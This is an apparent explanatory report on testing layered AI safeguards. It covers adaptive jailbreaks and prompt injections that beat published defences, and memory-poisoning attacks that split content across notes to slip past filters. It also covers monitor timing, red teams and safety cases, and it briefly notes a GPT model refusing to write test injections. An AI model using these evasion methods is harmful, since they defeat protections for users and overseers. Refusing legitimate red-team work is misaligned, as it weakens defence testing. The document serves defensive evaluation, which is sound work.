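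The results also depended on how Yang counted referrals to a person. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't, and switching between the two counts reversed five of the study's conclusions. A company should count every referral as a catch only if its reviewers reliably stop dangerous actions. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment did not reliably stop them.

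Using AI for every stage of the work may create more shared blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which five coding agents, running 23 different models, wrote 48 versions of the same program. The versions had many failures in common. If similar models write, guard and test a company's software, the second and third may overlook a flaw that the first introduces.

### Attacking the assembled stack

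Yang's test had no attacker adapting to the gates. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used automated *jailbreaks* that adapted to seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, older model. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get harmful content from a model.

The researchers point out that "two layers fail together" can mean either that an attacker can get the same harmful request past each layer, using a different prompt for each, or that one prompt gets past both. Neither result determines how often an attacker can beat the whole stack, so they also attacked the stack directly.

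| Share of harmful requests that succeeded | All seven safeguards | Without the guard model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predicted from attacks on each safeguard alone | 2% | 47% |
| Measured on the assembled stack | 2% | 57% |
| Measured on the best single safeguard | 3% | 65% |

The guard model, a separate classifier of prompts and answers, provided almost all the protection. Without it, the other six safeguards only slightly reduced the share of requests that succeeded, which was 74% with no safeguards. Removing the guard model also revealed the error in the prediction, which its low miss rate had hidden.

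Predictions based on testing each layer alone also underestimated the false alarms. Of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, 60 were refused in at least one of the single-safeguard tests. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that were not refused in any of those tests. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, so they affect the rest of the stack.

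Alotaibi and Ahmed included a control that most tests of overlap lack. They ran the same attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguards and compared which requests succeeded each time. The correlation between runs averaged 0.62, while pairs of safeguards other than the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. Some requests are easier to get answered, and without this control, that effect would have looked like a weakness the safeguards share.

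### Attackers who know the defence

Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that how well a safeguard works depends on the attack. A filter for improbable text blocked every prompt that ended in a known string of odd characters, but none of 100 attack prompts built from fluent sentences. Even the guard model let through 19% of requests under a second type of attack, compared with 3% under the first.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When the attacks were adapted to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with adapted ones. PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate of the detectors, at 71%. Nasr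 and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures because the tests differed.

On a subset of the tests, human attackers in a public competition succeeded in every scenario, compared with 69% for automated search. The human result combines the attempts of more than 500 people, so it shows that each defence could be bypassed, but not that a typical attacker would find a way to do it.

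A layered defence still needs adaptive tests. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline with one classifier checking requests and another checking answers. On a set of clearly harmful requests, ordinary attacks never succeeded. An attack designed for the pipeline's separate stages succeeded 71% of the time, and one developed on a different pipeline, without access to the target, succeeded 33% of the time. These tests favoured the defence, because McKenzie and colleagues set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is stricter than most businesses could accept.

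Design constraints have faced fewer tests of this sort. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, the least-privilege system, on a small open model. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The adaptive test used a single handwritten template, so a more determined attacker might still succeed. *MetaPI* (2026) tested a range of defences with adaptive attacks and found none that kept both strong security and strong performance on ordinary tasks.

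Test results should also include how many attempts the attacker had. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The lower measured figure suggests that some targets were much harder than others, so the single-attempt rate can't be used to calculate the risk from a persistent attacker.

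### Which attacks belong in the count

Suppose the invoice company stages 200 attempts to poison the assistant's memory, with a filter checking each new note:

| Outcome | Attacks |
|---|---:|
| The filter rejected the note | 60 |
| The assistant stored the note but never retrieved it | 50 |
| The assistant retrieved the note but did not act on it | 30 |
| The attack succeeded | 60 |

The attack success rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%. The filter rejected only 60 of the 140 attacks that failed. The other 80 got past it and failed for other reasons, and some of the rejected 60 would also have failed without the filter. If 90 of the same 200 attacks succeed with the filter turned off, the filter prevented 30 successes, a third of the 90.

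Gao and colleagues use a similar breakdown in MemPoison, their study of memory attacks. They keep every valid poisoned run in the denominator and record where each attack ended. When an attack spread its content over several notes, 39% of runs got past the defences that check new notes but failed because the memory search didn't return all the pieces. When all the pieces did reach the model, they influenced its answer 84% of the time.

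The memory search returned only three notes at a time. In tests without a defence, split attacks succeeded much more often when the search returned more notes. A company that credited its filter with stopping these attacks could lose the protection just by increasing the number of notes returned.

The scoring can also count successes that the attack did not cause. Gao and colleagues tested a control that rejected every new note, so no poisoned note could enter memory. The scoring program still classified 3.7% of answers as poisoned.

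A defence can appear to work because the attack used to test it was weak. In *MetaPI*'s tests, attacks written by a GPT model succeeded only 29% of the time, partly because the model refused to write prompt injections. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, tried an automated attack that made no progress against most of the combinations of model and defence tested. The paper does not report this as a success for the defence, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Running the same attack on an undefended system first can reveal this problem. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defence is only weak evidence that the defence works.

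A change of denominator can also make a defence look worse. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success on fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. The fixed tests used 420 cases, but the adaptive tests used a subset of 40 that the paper describes as vulnerable, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would separate the effect of case selection from the effect of adapting the attacks.

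### What else a test should report

A report on coverage should name the attacks that nobody tested. Chen, Denis and colleagues, who studied attacks on agents' own files, describe four ways to time an attack: a single change, changes during busy periods, changes during quiet periods, and many small changes over a long time. They state that their main set of attacks uses only the first. Ma and colleagues found that agents were particularly vulnerable when the user's task was vague, so a test with only precise requests could understate the risk.

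*Selectivity* is the ability to stop malicious actions while letting similar legitimate ones through. To measure it, the company must test the defence on ordinary work that resembles the attacks, such as genuine changes of bank account. Gao and colleagues' best defence combined three methods and cut the rate of poisoned answers from 62.6% to 10.7%, while accuracy with clean memory fell only from 94.4% to 93.8%. But its filters automatically accepted the clean background notes, so the accuracy figure does not show how often they would reject a genuine update. In a separate test, where the answer depended on a legitimate new note, the control that rejected everything blocked every attack, but only 2.2% of its answers were correct.

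A detection rate also needs a deadline. An alarm prevents the loss only if:

> time to alarm + time to respond < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose a company's monitor raises an alarm in 90 of 100 staged frauds, 60 of them within ten minutes and the other 30 after an hour. If staff need 15 minutes to respond and the bank can recall a payment only within half an hour, the company detects 90% of the frauds but can stop only 60%. The 30 late alarms may still help it prevent the next fraud.

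Recovery needs its own score, because a score that combined it with detection could make a system that noticed every attack but restored the wrong backup look better than it is. The recovery score should count the genuine notes and settings lost as well as the damage reversed. A realistic test should also make staff find the clean backup without telling them when the attack began.

Finally, the company should repeat the test with one layer removed at a time. Suppose 8 of 200 staged attacks cause a loss when every layer is on. Removing the monitor leaves the number at 8, and removing the payment tool's register rule raises it to 9, but removing both raises it to 64. Testing layers only one at a time would make both of these look dispensable, so layers that cover the same attacks also need testing in pairs. The attackers need time to adapt to each version, because an attack designed for the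 full system may be a poor test of one with layers removed.

### Benchmarks, red teams and written arguments

A benchmark runs the same attacks on every system, so it is good for comparing two defences or noticing that an update has made one worse. Because the attacks are fixed, a low attack success rate is only weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts. A high rate is more informative, since a defence that fails against known attacks will probably fail against new ones.

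A *red team* is a group that tries to break a system with its owner's permission. A single success proves that a way in exists, but a failure is harder to interpret because it depends on the team's skill, time and knowledge of the defence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or looser detection thresholds, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the defences, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

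Neither kind of test shows whether a system is safe enough to use. A *safety case* is a written argument that it is, with evidence for each claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets one out for a hypothetical assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm. A red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards. To estimate the risk, the developer combines this measurement with estimates of how much time real attackers would spend. Testing continues after release, and the developer must be able to correct the system before the forecast risk exceeds a set limit. The example allows a month for this.

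The value of such an argument depends on its assumptions. Clymer and colleagues assume, among other things, that the red team is more competent than the attackers it represents and that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones. They also suggest testing account bans separately and adding the resulting delay to the red team's times. Separate testing is practical because constant bans would interrupt the other tests, but Alotaibi and Ahmed's results are a reason to test the complete system too.

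A precise number in a safety case can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists objections to its own example case, including that the target of 1 in 10,000 in its main claim has no derivation. Such a figure would be hard to support with testing alone. To show a success rate below 1 in 10,000 per attack at 95% confidence, the company would need about 30,000 independent attacks to fail in a row, and the result would apply only to attacks like those in the sample.

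A design constraint can support a narrower claim with much less testing. The invoice company could argue that a forged letter can't cost it more than €5,000 per new account. To support this, it would show that the payment tool's code enforces the cap, that the assistant has no other way to send money, and that only a phone call to a number already on file can lift the cap. A reviewer can check each point separately. If a red team then found a second tool that could make payments, the company would know which part of the argument had failed and what to fix.
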